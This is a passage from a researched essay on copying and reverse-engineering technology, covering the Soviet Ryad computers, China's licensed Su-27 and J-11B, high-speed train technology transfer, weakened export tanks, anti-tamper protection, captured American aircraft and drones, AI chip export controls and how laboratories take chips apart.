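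Critics of the decision can cite the BESM-6, a Soviet design whose processor, according to Goodman, was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other mass-produced Soviet computer until 1973. But its memory was slow, its peripheral equipment was unreliable, and the Soviet Union built only 454. The BESM-6 is evidence that Soviet engineers could design a good processor, but not that they could supply thousands of offices with computers and software.

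The best evidence for the decision comes from other companies that copied IBM. Amdahl in the United States and Fujitsu in Japan also made IBM-compatible computers, and Przhijalkovskiy reports that from 1976 these used large chips that IBM's own computers did not yet have. Both companies followed IBM's architecture and still got ahead of IBM in hardware, because they had access to a strong chip industry.

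Soviet computing also lagged in areas where nobody was copying the System/360. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) puts the American lead at three to five years in memory chips and about a decade in magnetic disks. The Soviet supercomputer programme, Elbrus, was separate from the Ryads, yet the CIA expected no Soviet supercomputer before 1985, nine years after the first American commercial one. An original mainframe would have needed the same scarce chips and disk drives, and would have lacked IBM's software. Weak components therefore probably account for most of the lag, although the commitment to IBM made them harder to work around.

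### What happened to the forecast

By 1985 the CIA judged that the United States led in every field of general-purpose computing, and it expected that lead to grow slightly over the rest of the decade. Its 1980 forecast, which was more pessimistic about Soviet computing, proved fairly accurate for the computers that most Soviet users had. Two models, the ES-1036 and ES-1046, made up more than two-thirds of production between 1986 and 1990. They performed 400,000 and 1.3 million operations per second, respectively, while the CIA had described American data-processing computers as capable of several million in 1973. The forecast underestimated the best Soviet machine, the ES-1066, which reached 5.5 million, but factories built only about 420 of them.

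The large chips that the designers had been waiting for did not arrive in time. IBM, Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi were using such chips by 1984. According to Przhijalkovskiy, almost nothing came of the Soviet models planned around them, the ES-1037, ES-1047 and ES-1067. The first Ryad with experimental large chips passed its tests in 1988, but the factory chosen to make it refused, saying it lacked the money and equipment. Another model was ready in 1995, but the Russian market for such computers had collapsed by then, and only one was built.

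About 1,500 Ryad users eventually replaced their machines with cheap second-hand IBM mainframes. Two Russian companies that grew out of the Unified System's lead institute made a business of moving old Ryad software onto IBM computers.

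## Copying under licence: the Su-27 fighter and Chinese high-speed trains

Tupolev's engineers had to measure each part of the B-29 and guess how precisely Boeing had meant to make it. A licensed manufacturer gets the owner's drawings, which give the material and the permitted error for every part. The owner may also supply tooling (the moulds, fixtures and machine settings that shape the parts), instructions for each production step, and training. If the first parts come out wrong, the licensee can ask the designers why, instead of having to find the mistake alone as an unlicensed copier would.

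*International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2016) describes the contracts under which foreign companies taught Chinese manufacturers to build high-speed trains. A contract normally covered access to blueprints, manufacturing instructions, training for engineers and joint work on adapting the train to Chinese conditions, but not the principles of the design or the data behind them. The Chinese engineers learned how to build the train but not why it was designed that way, so they had to reverse-engineer it to develop new versions.

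China signed licensing deals for a Russian fighter in the 1990s and for foreign trains from 2004. In both cases it later built its own versions, and the sellers complained of copying. But the fighter deal left out the engine, and China took many years to replace it.

### From Su-27 kits to the J-11B

The Su-27 is a twin-engined fighter from the Sukhoi design bureau. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reports that China received 26 of them in 1992 and another 24 in 1996. By then Russia had sold China a licence to build up to 200 more at a factory in Shenyang, under the name J-11. Aviation Week's *Shenyang J-11/J-15/J-16* dates the licence to 1995 and gives its terms as 15 years and more than $2 billion.

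Shenyang began by assembling kits from Sukhoi's factory at Komsomolsk, in the Russian Far East, and finished the first two fighters in December 1998. It was supposed to make more of each aircraft itself over time, until Komsomolsk supplied only about 30 percent of the parts. Gilli and Gilli describe how Russian experts first taught Chinese workers to assemble the fighter from imported materials and then trained them to make key materials in China. But according to The National Interest's *China Stole This Fighter From Russia*, Russia agreed to the deal on condition that it would still supply the engines and avionics (the aircraft's electronics).

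Production started slowly. The Federation of American Scientists put Shenyang's capacity at 15 to 20 fighters a year, but the factory planned to assemble only 15 in the three years from 1998 to 2000.

China ended the arrangement about halfway through. In November 2004 the Russian newspaper Vremya Novostei reported that Shenyang had assembled 95 fighters and that China had asked Sukhoi in May to stop sending kits (reposted by forum user gf0012-aust, in *China Stops Production of Fighter Jets Under Russian License*). Aviation Week counts 105 kits in total. Chinese officials said the fighter no longer met the air force's needs. This was at least partly true, since the air force wanted fighters that could use precision-guided weapons.

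Three years later China revealed that Shenyang was building the J-11B, a version of the Su-27 with Chinese systems and no Russian licence. Russian officials confirmed in February 2009 that they considered the J-11B a copy that violated intellectual property agreements, as domain-b's *AeroIndia 2009* (2009) reports. Sukhoi's director, Mikhail Pogosyan, said the two countries were discussing the matter.

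The complaints had little visible effect. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2012), a secondary source, reports that Russia wanted a contract for the newer Su-35 to ban unauthorised copying, and that China refused to buy the fighter on those terms. China nevertheless bought 24 Su-35s in 2016. Gilli and Gilli argue that the purchase suggests Shenyang could not yet match Sukhoi's best work, although they admit that China's reasons are unknown.

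The Carnegie Endowment (2016), an American think tank, expected fighters descended from the Su-27 to form the core of Chinese air power for another 10 to 15 years. One of them, the carrier-based J-15, is modelled on the Su-33, a naval relative of the Su-27 that China bought from Ukraine without a licence. Shenyang had already assembled about 100 close relatives of the Su-33 with Russian help, so it knew much more about the aircraft than Tupolev's team had known about the B-29 when copying it to make the Tu-4.

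### The engine that Russia kept

Modern fighters use turbofans, jet engines in which a fan pushes some of the air around the hot core. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate that an error of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can significantly affect how the system works. In an article for The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they add that even a 0.1 percent probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. A nearly correct copy of an engine may therefore be useless.

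China's own engine for these fighters is the WS-10. At one point, the Chinese engines in the J-11 reportedly needed an overhaul after every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 hours for the Su-27's Russian engines.

China therefore kept using Russian engines, including in early J-20 stealth fighters. Three of the four J-20s it flew at the Zhuhai airshow in November 2018 had Russian engines. At the next Zhuhai show, in 2021, it displayed two J-20s with Chinese engines (Yeo, 2021, *China preps rollout of a new carrier-based fighter jet*).

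The naval fighters took longer to get Chinese engines. Kadidal and Narayanan, in *China's J-15 naval jet appears with indigenous WS-10 engines*, spotted what looked like a pair of WS-10s on a J-15 in factory footage that Chinese television broadcast ten years after the aircraft's first sea trials. By December 2026 a J-15 variant with a naval WS-10 was in service. *編號「040081」殲-15T現身珠海 陸自產「海太行」發動機曝光* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, adds that the J-10C, the J-16 and some J-20s had used the WS-10 for years.

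China could thus build the airframe, for which it had drawings and teachers, long before it had a dependable engine. A fighter engine is probably harder to make than an airframe even with good teachers, so the lack of them may not explain the whole delay. But by keeping engine production at home, Russia made sure that China would have to keep buying engines from it after the licence collapsed.

### What the train makers agreed to teach

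In 2004 China's railways were running at full capacity but meeting only 35 percent of freight demand. Liu Zhijun, who had become railway minister the year before, wanted high-speed trains quickly. Knowledge at Wharton's *China's Awkward Quest for Bullet Train Technology* reports that his ministry invited bids for 200 trains that could reach 200 km/h. The winners would have to adapt their trains to Chinese standards, assemble them through local joint ventures, and transfer technology for systems such as brakes and train control networks. Alstom of France, Siemens of Germany, Bombardier of Canada and Kawasaki Heavy Industries of Japan all bid.

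METRO Magazine's *Kawasaki, Alstom, Bombardier win China contracts* (2004) reports that the three companies won contracts in August 2004. Siemens was not among them, but in 2005 it agreed to work with a Chinese partner to build 60 trains based on its Velaro model, according to Railway Technology's *China high speed rail*.

Each of the four companies eventually transferred the complete manufacturing procedures for one type of train. Bombardier's train became the CRH1, Kawasaki's the CRH2, Siemens's the CRH3 and Alstom's the CRH5. The Kawasaki contract covered 60 trains based on a Japanese Shinkansen model, as well as technology worth 600 million yuan, or very roughly $100 million. The technology went to Sifang, a factory in Qingdao that belonged to CSR. CSR and CNR were the two state-owned groups that made China's trains.

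The ministry also bought the technology for important components from other companies, including Mitsubishi, Hitachi and ABB. These components included traction motors, brakes and pantographs, the arms that draw current from the overhead wire. An official yearbook entry for CNR's factory in Dalian lists technology from Toshiba for the electric drive, control system, bogies (the wheeled frames under a rail vehicle) and body design, and gearbox technology from the German company Voith. The train makers had several sources of technology for almost every part of the train, whereas Shenyang had only one source and no rights to the engine.

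The transfers took place between 2004 and 2006. By 2007, according to a former chief engineer of the ministry, China had "mastered the core technologies". In 2008 the railway and science ministries agreed to develop a network for trains running at 350 km/h or more. The new Chinese trains on the Beijing–Shanghai line had a top speed of 380 km/h. The trains in the original contracts were much slower, but Lin and his co-authors give their top speed as 250 km/h in the 2016 paper and 200 km/h in a summary for the London School of Economics.

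### Copying or "re-innovation"

The Chinese government called its approach "re-innovation". According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development*, companies were to master the foreign technology, improve it with help from national research institutes, and create Chinese brands that could compete internationally.

Kawasaki said that it deeply regretted its partnership with Sifang and planned to sue for patent infringement, according to Fortune's *Did China steal Japan's high speed train* (2013). The Chinese economist Li Daokui told a conference that foreign companies shouldn't worry too much about imitators, because these "bandit innovators" would enlarge the market for everybody. But *Heading Off Track* (2021), a report by the American technology think tank ITIF, recommends that governments block Chinese takeovers of their rail companies on the grounds that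 Chinese firms benefit from stolen intellectual property and huge subsidies.

Under patent law, the Chinese companies could patent what they developed from the technology they had received, but not the received technology itself. The dispute is about how much of the technology in the newer trains they developed themselves.

The difference in speed is evidence that Chinese engineers did substantial work of their own. At high speed, air resistance grows roughly with the square of a train's speed, and the power needed to overcome it grows with the cube. A train therefore faces about 2.3 times as much air resistance at 380 km/h as at 250 km/h, and needs about 3.5 times as much power to overcome it. Engineers could not have reached the higher speed by following the old blueprints, and they had not received the design principles under the contracts. But an improved train can still contain parts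 that infringe someone's patents, so the higher speed doesn't settle Kawasaki's complaint.

The legal answer may not matter much for the sellers' business. China Economic Review's *High speed rail world's loss China's gain* describes foreign train makers competing against a rival that used their own technology and could greatly undercut their prices.

### What the transfers did for Chinese patents

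Lin, Qin and Xie tried to measure how much the rail transfers increased innovation in China. The transfers suited such a study because the decision was sudden and official yearbooks recorded which factories received which technology. CSR and CNR had 33 subsidiaries in 25 cities. The economists counted successful patent applications from each city by filing year and field of technology, from 1996 onwards.

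Simply counting railway patents before and after 2004 would not have worked. Chinese patenting was growing everywhere, the cities with train factories were bigger and richer than most, and the whole country had begun building railways. The economists therefore used a method called triple differences. They worked with the logarithm of the number of patents, so that they were comparing rates of growth:

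effect = (growth in rail fields − growth in other fields, in cities with the factories) − (growth in rail fields − growth in other fields, in all other cities)

The first bracket removes the effect of anything that made a city more inventive in general, and subtracting the second removes the effect of anything that increased railway patents nationwide.

Between 2004 and 2010, the raw average number of rail-related patents rose from 63 to 384 in cities with the factories and from 12 to 53 in the others. The economists' full calculation gave an increase of 42 percent due to the transfers, although this was strictly a rise of 0.42 in the logarithm, which would be closer to 53 percent. When they left out patents from CSR, CNR and their certified suppliers, an increase of 20 percent remained, so companies that had received no foreign trains or rail contracts were also inventing more. As a check,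 they repeated the calculation 100 times with randomly chosen fields in place of the rail fields and found a significant increase only three times.

Almost all of this wider benefit appeared in cities whose universities had already patented in related fields. That fits the idea that a recipient needs some expertise before it can learn much from foreign technology. The published version of the study, *Does foreign technology transfer spur domestic innovation?* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2021), also reports higher productivity and revenue growth at nearby firms.

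The 42 percent probably includes more than the effect of foreign blueprints. From 2008 the science ministry funded rail research at universities and laboratories, often jointly with CSR or CNR, and this money went to many of the same fields and cities as the foreign technology. A patent count also can't show whether an invention was important. The study is good evidence that China's programme of transfer and research produced a lot of follow-up work, but weaker evidence of how much of that work was due to the foreign companies' help.

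### Have weapons become too complex to copy?

Gilli and Gilli argue that imitating a weapon is worthwhile only if the imitator can build up the necessary laboratories, factories and skilled staff fairly easily, and if the inventor's know-how spreads. They think the complexity of modern weapons has undermined both conditions, so imitation is no longer worthwhile.

By one count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, while the F-35 had 5.6 million in 2015. Possible conflicts between parts grow faster than the number of parts, because *n* parts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many parts make about 100 times as many pairs. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do. The component counts are rough, however, and if the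 B-29 had 105,000 parts, which is uncertain, complexity grew less steeply than these counts suggest.

They add that the unwritten know-how is now spread across large organisations. One of their best examples is Fogbank, a material the United States uses in its nuclear warheads. When the country needed more, it had kept few records of how to make it, and most of the experts had left. Remaking it took ten years and more than $90 million.

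Gilli and Gilli compare China's effort to match the American F-22 stealth fighter with Germany's effort to match the British battleship *Dreadnought*. Britain commissioned the *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had comparable ships within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shots and 2.3 percent of German shots hit their targets. The F-22 entered service in 2005. China had stolen American design data, could examine an F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999, and spent about $22 billion on engines between 2010 and 2015. But its J-20 did not enter service until 2017, and Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22.

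They also argue that copying saved China little money, putting the J-20 at $100 million to $120 million per aircraft and the F-22 at $143 million. They calculate a saving of 14 to 20 percent, but the saving at those prices is 16 to 30 percent.

The J-20's engines still support their case in late 2026. China designed the fighter for a more powerful engine, the WS-15, which should let it fly faster than sound for long periods without afterburners, as the F-22 can. *China's J-20 stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (Army Recognition, 2026) reports that the manufacturer published pictures in January 2026 of an upgraded J-20A that apparently had WS-15s. But the two J-20As that appeared at Zhuhai in early December, both from an operational unit, still had WS-10s. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) suggests that the WS-15 may still have problems,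 or that the latest WS-10s may be good enough. It is unclear how many J-20s have the engine China planned for them, 21 years after the F-22 entered service.

The rest of the record is less favourable to Gilli and Gilli. The WS-10, whose reliability they doubted in 2019, became the J-20's standard engine. Defence Security Asia reports that China had more than 300 J-20s by October 2025, while the United States bought fewer than 200 F-22s. China also began testing two "sixth-generation" fighters in December 2024, which the Pentagon thinks could be operational by 2035, according to FlightGlobal. Production numbers don't prove quality, but in the late 1990s the only combat aircraft China could build without foreign kits were based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s.

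That starting point also weakens the comparison with Germany. Germany's shipbuilders were behind Britain's in 1906, but its steelmaker Krupp already made better armour than the British did. China had no such strength in engines or electronics. Differences between the two countries' industries may therefore explain part of the gap between five years and twenty.

Gilli and Gilli mostly measure how far China still was from the United States, which doesn't show how much time copying had saved. Without Su-27s, Russian instructors or stolen data, China might have been much further behind. Their evidence is strong against the belief that copying lets a country catch up quickly, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that copying no longer saves time.

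The trains are a problem for a broader version of their theory. They are also complex machines, yet Chinese companies went from foreign blueprints to faster trains of their own within about a decade. Gilli and Gilli could reply that weapons require a precision that civilian industry does not need. They also write that unwritten know-how passes best between people who meet face to face, and the railway ministry had paid for such contact when it bought training and joint design work. Complexity may protect a seller from a rival who has only the product, but it protects the seller much less once its engineers are teaching the rival.

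### Why sellers agree

The contracts required the train makers to teach a potential competitor, so they could see the danger. But Kawasaki, Alstom and Bombardier were short of business in 2004, and the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes the foreign suppliers as eager for access to the Chinese market. The suppliers may also have expected to stay ahead, because the trains they were teaching Chinese manufacturers to build were fairly slow.

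Competition between the sellers made it harder to refuse. Suppose that a sale would earn a company *R*, and that a Chinese competitor would later cost it *L*. If the company refuses, it may lose *L* anyway, because another seller may take the contract or China may succeed alone. Call the probability of this *q*. Selling then brings *R* − *L*, while refusing brings an expected loss of *qL*, so the company does better by selling whenever

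*R* > (1 − *q*)*L*.

If the sale is worth $100 million and the later competitor would cost the seller $500 million, a sole supplier that puts *q* at 0.1 should refuse, because the sale would have to be worth more than $450 million. A company with three eager rivals might put *q* at 0.9, in which case it should sell, because the sale would only have to be worth more than $50 million. The railway ministry at first considered relying on Japanese technology alone, as Taiwan had done, but inviting four bidders put it in a much stronger position.

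Russia had less competition, because the United States and Western Europe had stopped selling weapons to China after the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. However, its arms industry had lost most of its orders at home when the Soviet Union collapsed, so $2 billion or more mattered a great deal to it. Russia also reduced the later loss by keeping engine production to itself. A seller can also reduce the loss by exporting a weakened version of its product.

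The formula leaves out how much sellers care about the future. A manager who needs orders this year may give little weight to a competitor that will appear in ten years, especially if someone else will be running the company by then. Kawasaki later regretted its 2004 decision, but the decision may still have been right, because if Kawasaki had refused, one of the other three bidders would probably have trained the engineers at Sifang instead.

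## Weakened export models and anti-tamper protection

Russia limited what China could learn from the Su-27 by keeping engine production at home. A seller can also deliver a complete, working weapon and protect its secrets by selling a lesser version or making the weapon hard to study. Both methods also guard against others besides the buyer, because an army can lose a weapon in battle or quietly let another country examine it.

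### Soviet export tanks

The Soviet Union sold its T-72 tank around the world and let Poland and Czechoslovakia build it. Western writers nicknamed the export versions "monkey models". According to *T-72M*, an entry in an online weapons reference, the common export versions differed from the Soviet T-72A they were based on mainly in having simpler armour, sights and fire control, and more basic ammunition.

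A seller can weaken a tank's turret without changing how it looks. The T-72A's cast steel turret had a cavity filled with quartz or sand. According to StrategyPage's *Armor* (2015), the export T-72M had a different filling that protected less against explosive warheads and armour-piercing shot. Export tanks also lacked the lining that shielded Soviet crews from radiation. A buyer would have had to cut the turret open to see the filling, and would have learned only about the weaker one.

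Below the Turret Ring (2015), a blog about tanks, argues that only the T-72M had worse armour than its Soviet original and that the export models differed mainly in age. The T-72A dates from 1979, while its later export counterpart, the T-72M1, went into production in the Soviet Union in 1982 and in Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1986. None of these sources is very strong, but they agree that the T-72M's armour was worse, and according to the reference entry, all but the earliest export models performed much like Soviet ones. The delay of three to seven years may have protected Soviet tank design more than the missing parts did.

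Outsiders who judged the Soviet army by these tanks could easily underestimate it. American forces destroyed many Iraqi T-72s in 1991 and lost very few tanks of their own, but Iraq had export models. The Soviet army had been receiving the better-protected T-72B since 1985. An enemy that underestimates a tank may prepare too little for it, which helps the tank's owner. But customers saw the same battles and had little reason to want a tank that seemed to lose so easily.

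The United States had even less success selling a weakened fighter. In 1980 the Carter administration, which wanted to restrain exports of front-line weapons, allowed American companies to develop less capable fighters for foreign customers. General Dynamics built the F-16/79 by replacing the F-16's modern turbofan with the J79, an engine from the 1950s. No air force ever received one. The Reagan administration soon loosened the policy, and customers bought the regular F-16 instead. A weakened model sells only if the buyer can't get the full version or an equally good competitor. Most buyers of the T-72M had fewer alternatives.

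### Making a weapon hard to study

A seller that wants to export the full version can try to stop people from finding out how it works. One method is to cover the microchips with a thin opaque coating that is difficult to remove without wrecking them. Another is to encrypt the software, so that anyone who copies it from the memory gets only scrambled data. The weapon must hold the key somewhere in order to run its own software, so designers may add sensors that erase the key when someone opens the case. (AI companies, which never hand over their product, can shorten or alter a model's answers instead.)

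The seller can also withhold the source code, the human-readable form in which a program is written, and supply only the code that the machine runs. The United States did this with the F-35 fighter, even though its closest allies helped pay for its development. Without the source code, those allies depend on the United States for most software changes. Britain, the largest foreign contributor, warned in 2006 that it might not buy the F-35 unless it received enough technology to operate and modify the aircraft independently. Britain did eventually buy it, but the dispute shows that allies can see such protection as a sign of distrust.

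In 1999 the US Defense Department ordered the armed services to use anti-tamper techniques on weapons with critical technologies. The techniques were meant to delay or discourage reverse engineering but not prevent it, according to *DOD Needs to Better Support Program Managers' Implementation of Anti-Tamper Protection* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO (now called the Government Accountability Office). GAO closely examined six weapons programmes that had tried to follow the policy.

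Two of the programmes estimated that protection would add about 10 percent to their costs, or $31 million in one case and $56 million in the other. A third turned down some of the techniques in a contractor's $35 million proposal and awarded it a $12.5 million contract for anti-tamper work. That work contributed to a six-month delay. A fourth expected to spend $87 million on protecting two technologies, half of it on tests, and estimated that the work might take five years.

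The protection could also damage the weapon. In one programme a coating made the system malfunction, and a national laboratory's attempt to fix the problem melted key components. The contractor eventually developed a coating that worked. Another programme needed a technique that was four years behind schedule, so it planned to keep the equipment in a locked room guarded by American personnel whenever it was abroad.

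These figures may overstate the normal cost, because several programmes added protection when the design was well advanced. Defense Department officials told GAO that planning for protection from the start was cheaper. However, programme managers often did not know what to protect. One manager listed 400 critical technologies, which an intelligence agency cut to about 50. In another case, two services used the same technology but only one protected it, so an enemy could have learned the secret from the other service's weapon. In a follow-up report in 2008, GAO still saw an increased risk that some technologies would go without adequate protection.

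Some programme managers planned to add protection only if the government approved their weapon for export. But buyers are not the only danger, because armed forces also lose weapons they have never sold. One manager told GAO that a system needed no protection because none of its critical technologies were classified. By then, the programme had lost about 30 of these systems in military operations.

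### The spy plane on Hainan

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3, an aircraft that intercepts radio and radar signals, over the South China Sea. The EP-3's pilot landed the damaged plane at a Chinese air base on the island of Hainan. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and returned the aircraft in pieces.

The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) describes an internal investigation by the US Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA). The crew had about 40 minutes between the collision and the landing but had never practised destroying their equipment. With no shredder and only a blunt axe, they tore up papers by hand, stamped on laptops and smashed screens. This destroyed the displays but left intact the tuners and signal processors, the most important parts of the interception equipment. The crew did erase the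 memory of the encryption devices, which is roughly what an automatic anti-tamper system would have done.

The codes that remained on board posed a limited risk because the military changed its keys daily and replaced that day's keys within 15 hours. The investigators worried more about what China could learn from the design of the American encryption equipment. If China copied the equipment's methods for generating random numbers and handling failures, the NSA would find Chinese messages harder to read. The investigators thought the most sensitive material on the plane was the list of Chinese signals that the crew had orders to collect.

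The investigators could document what the crew left behind, but not what Chinese engineers learned from it. They rated the losses medium to low, but acknowledged that nobody had kept a full inventory of the secret material on board. Three months after the landing, the United States had detected no change in how China communicated. In 2010 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that American officials had learned in late 2008 that China could read some US naval communications, and linked this to the EP-3. The Intercept points out that Hersh did not explain why anyone believed the two were connected.

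### The drone in Iran

In December 2011 Iran recovered a nearly intact RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth drone. An unnamed Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had brought it down by "spoofing" its satellite navigation, which means sending false signals so that the drone miscalculates its position. The Aviationist (2026), an aviation news site, notes that the drone may instead have malfunctioned and come down in Iran by chance.

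Iran certainly had the RQ-170 drone, and it got some data out of it. In February 2013, Iran released video the drone had recorded over Kandahar, Afghanistan, so either nothing had erased the recording or Iran had got past the protection. The Pentagon keeps its anti-tamper techniques secret, so outsiders can't tell which ones the RQ-170 had or how well they worked.

In May 2014 Iran displayed what it called a copy, the Shahed 171 Simorgh, next to the original. USNI News' *Iranian Copy of U.S. Unmanned Stealth Aircraft is a Fake* quotes industry sources who dismissed Iran's copies as cheap mock-ups. Later evidence suggests this judgment was too harsh. In 2023 Iran published footage of drone bodies coming out of moulds, workers installing electronics, and drones in flight. Some drones in the family are only 40 or 60 percent of the RQ-170's size, and some have piston engines instead of jets.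 In April 2026 the US military released video of a strike on one of these drones, though according to The Aviationist the target may have been a decoy.

Iran seems to have copied the shape, which is the easiest part to measure. Nadimi (2016), in *Iran Shows Off Its Bounty of Crashed Drones and New UAVs*, judged that Iran might be close to matching the original's aerodynamics but still years from reproducing its internal systems and electronics. One copy carried bombs under its body, which would have ruined its stealth. Tupolev's team did reproduce the B-29's electronics, but it had several aircraft and much of Soviet industry to work with.

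KKrVA, the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, reports that analysts believe Iran used lessons from the RQ-170's flight controls to improve its other drones, but it calls this an inference, not confirmed intelligence. The cheap Shahed-136, which Russia has used in large numbers against Ukraine, is an Iranian design and not a copy of the RQ-170.

### Refusing to sell the F-22

The surest way to keep a weapon's technology from a buyer is not to sell the weapon. Since the late 1990s, Congress has prohibited sales of the F-22 stealth fighter to any foreign government, including close allies. Japan wanted the F-22 and would probably have paid a very high price for it, but bought the F-35 instead.

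The ban on exporting the F-22 let the United States keep the full version for itself without designing a weakened model. But it also left the US Air Force as the only customer, so when the Air Force stopped ordering the jet, there were no foreign orders to keep the production line open. The F-35 has many foreign buyers, who share its costs and will keep its factories busy for years.

No rival has been able to take apart an exported F-22, but an export ban does not protect against theft or a crash in hostile territory. The United States never sold the B-29, the EP-3 or the RQ-170 to the countries that got hold of them.

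### Slower AI chips for China

The United States limits the AI chips that China can buy mainly to withhold computing power, not to hide how the chips work. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its limits in 2023. American rules score a chip's speed by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's much faster H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* converts to a score of 15,832. The H20 scores about 2,370.

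Nvidia cut the H20's calculating speed but kept about five-sixths of the H200's memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its stored data. Bandwidth often matters more than calculating speed for running a trained model, so the H20 was better at that work than its score suggests. Sellers naturally reduce what the rules measure and keep as much of the chip's other performance as they can.

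A buyer can also make up for slow chips by using more of them, which does not work with tank armour. By this score, six or seven H20s can match the computing power of one H200, although they use more electricity and have to exchange more data. Limiting the speed of exported chips therefore does little unless the number sold is also limited.

In January 2026 the United States began to consider sales of the H200 itself to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory bandwidth. A seller's shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half its shipments of that chip to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the buyer must prevent unauthorised remote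 access to the chips. A separate 25 percent tariff applies when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. The H200 is a full-strength product, but Nvidia had newer and faster chips by then, so the policy resembled the late sale of the T-72M1 more than the thinning of the T-72M's armour.

American officials approved far more chips than China received. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would equal nearly six million H20s by the official score. But the Chinese government, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology, restricted imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s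 were sitting in Hong Kong in November, while several large Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without explanation.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, had long argued that giving up the Chinese market would hurt the United States. Lost sales do reduce the money available for research and leave Chinese chipmakers room to grow. But China's own import limits weaken the argument, because they suggest Nvidia would have lost much of this market even under looser American rules.

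Chinese companies could also avoid importing powerful chips by renting them in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, data centres have needed an American licence to use controlled chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm adds that, to prevent smuggling, the rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying American-owned companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule, as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports. The rule also burdens friendly countries such as Thailand, a treaty ally of the United States, whose companies now face a licensing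 requirement that their American competitors there can avoid.

Congress is considering further controls, including the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track advanced chips to prevent smuggling (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). Tracking might catch smugglers without making the chips slower, but it could put off legitimate customers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Compulsory tracking would give foreign buyers a better reason for such suspicions.

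## Computer chips: what taking them apart shows and what it does not

Specialist laboratories can take apart almost any chip on sale, including the slower versions made for export, and measure parts a few billionths of a metre across. But a finished chip reveals more about how it was designed than how it was made, and the Defense Science Board had found that the critical know-how for semiconductors was in manufacturing.

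### How a laboratory takes a chip apart

The working part of a chip is the die, a thin piece of silicon with transistors (tiny electrical switches) at the bottom and layers of metal wiring above them. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 187 papers on recovering circuits from chips. The usual procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Technicians open the package, usually by dissolving its plastic in acid, and photograph the die.
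2. They sacrifice one specimen by cutting through all its layers. The cross-section shows what each layer consists of and how thick it is, and an electron microscope can measure the transistors and wires.
3. They strip another specimen one layer at a time by etching, polishing or bombarding it with ions. The surface has to stay flat, and they have to stop at the right moment or they will damage the next layer.
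4. They photograph each exposed layer. An electron microscope sees only a small area at once, so a layer can take up to 1,000 images, which software joins into a mosaic and lines up with the layers above and below.
5. Software picks out the wires and transistors and compares them with a library of standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers build larger ones. Analysts used to do this by crawling over printed photographs.

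The result is a netlist, which records every logic gate and its connections. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a graph *G* = (*V*, *E*), where *V* is the set of gates and *E* is the set of wires between them. A netlist doesn't show what the circuit is for. To work that out, analysts still have to divide it into blocks, match these to known designs and trace how data flows through them. These steps have no fixed order.

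A modern chip may have billions of transistors, and recovering its whole circuit takes a huge amount of work and equipment that costs millions of dollars. Karadağ and colleagues see a widening gap between academic research and current chips. They tested 30 published tools and data sets and could reproduce the key results with only seven. Government and commercial laboratories may be well ahead of academic researchers, but they publish little.

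The first two steps are enough to judge how good a factory is. The cross-section shows the dimensions, and a laboratory with a database of known processes can often identify the one used to make the chip.

### What a chip reveals about the factory

A factory makes a chip in hundreds of steps of depositing materials, printing patterns with light, etching and heating. The finished chip contains no record of the temperatures, gases and timings used, or of the attempts that failed. Taking chips apart also does not reveal the yield, the share of chips that work, because a laboratory that buys phones gets only chips that passed the factory's tests.

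Some steps do leave traces. To print a pattern, a lithography machine projects light onto a light-sensitive coating on the silicon. Most of these machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm), and can print lines about 80 nm apart in one exposure. For finer lines, the manufacturer can coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and remove the line itself, which leaves two thin walls in place of one line. After *n* rounds of this, the finest possible spacing is about

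80 nm / 2ⁿ

or 40 nm after one round and 20 nm after two.

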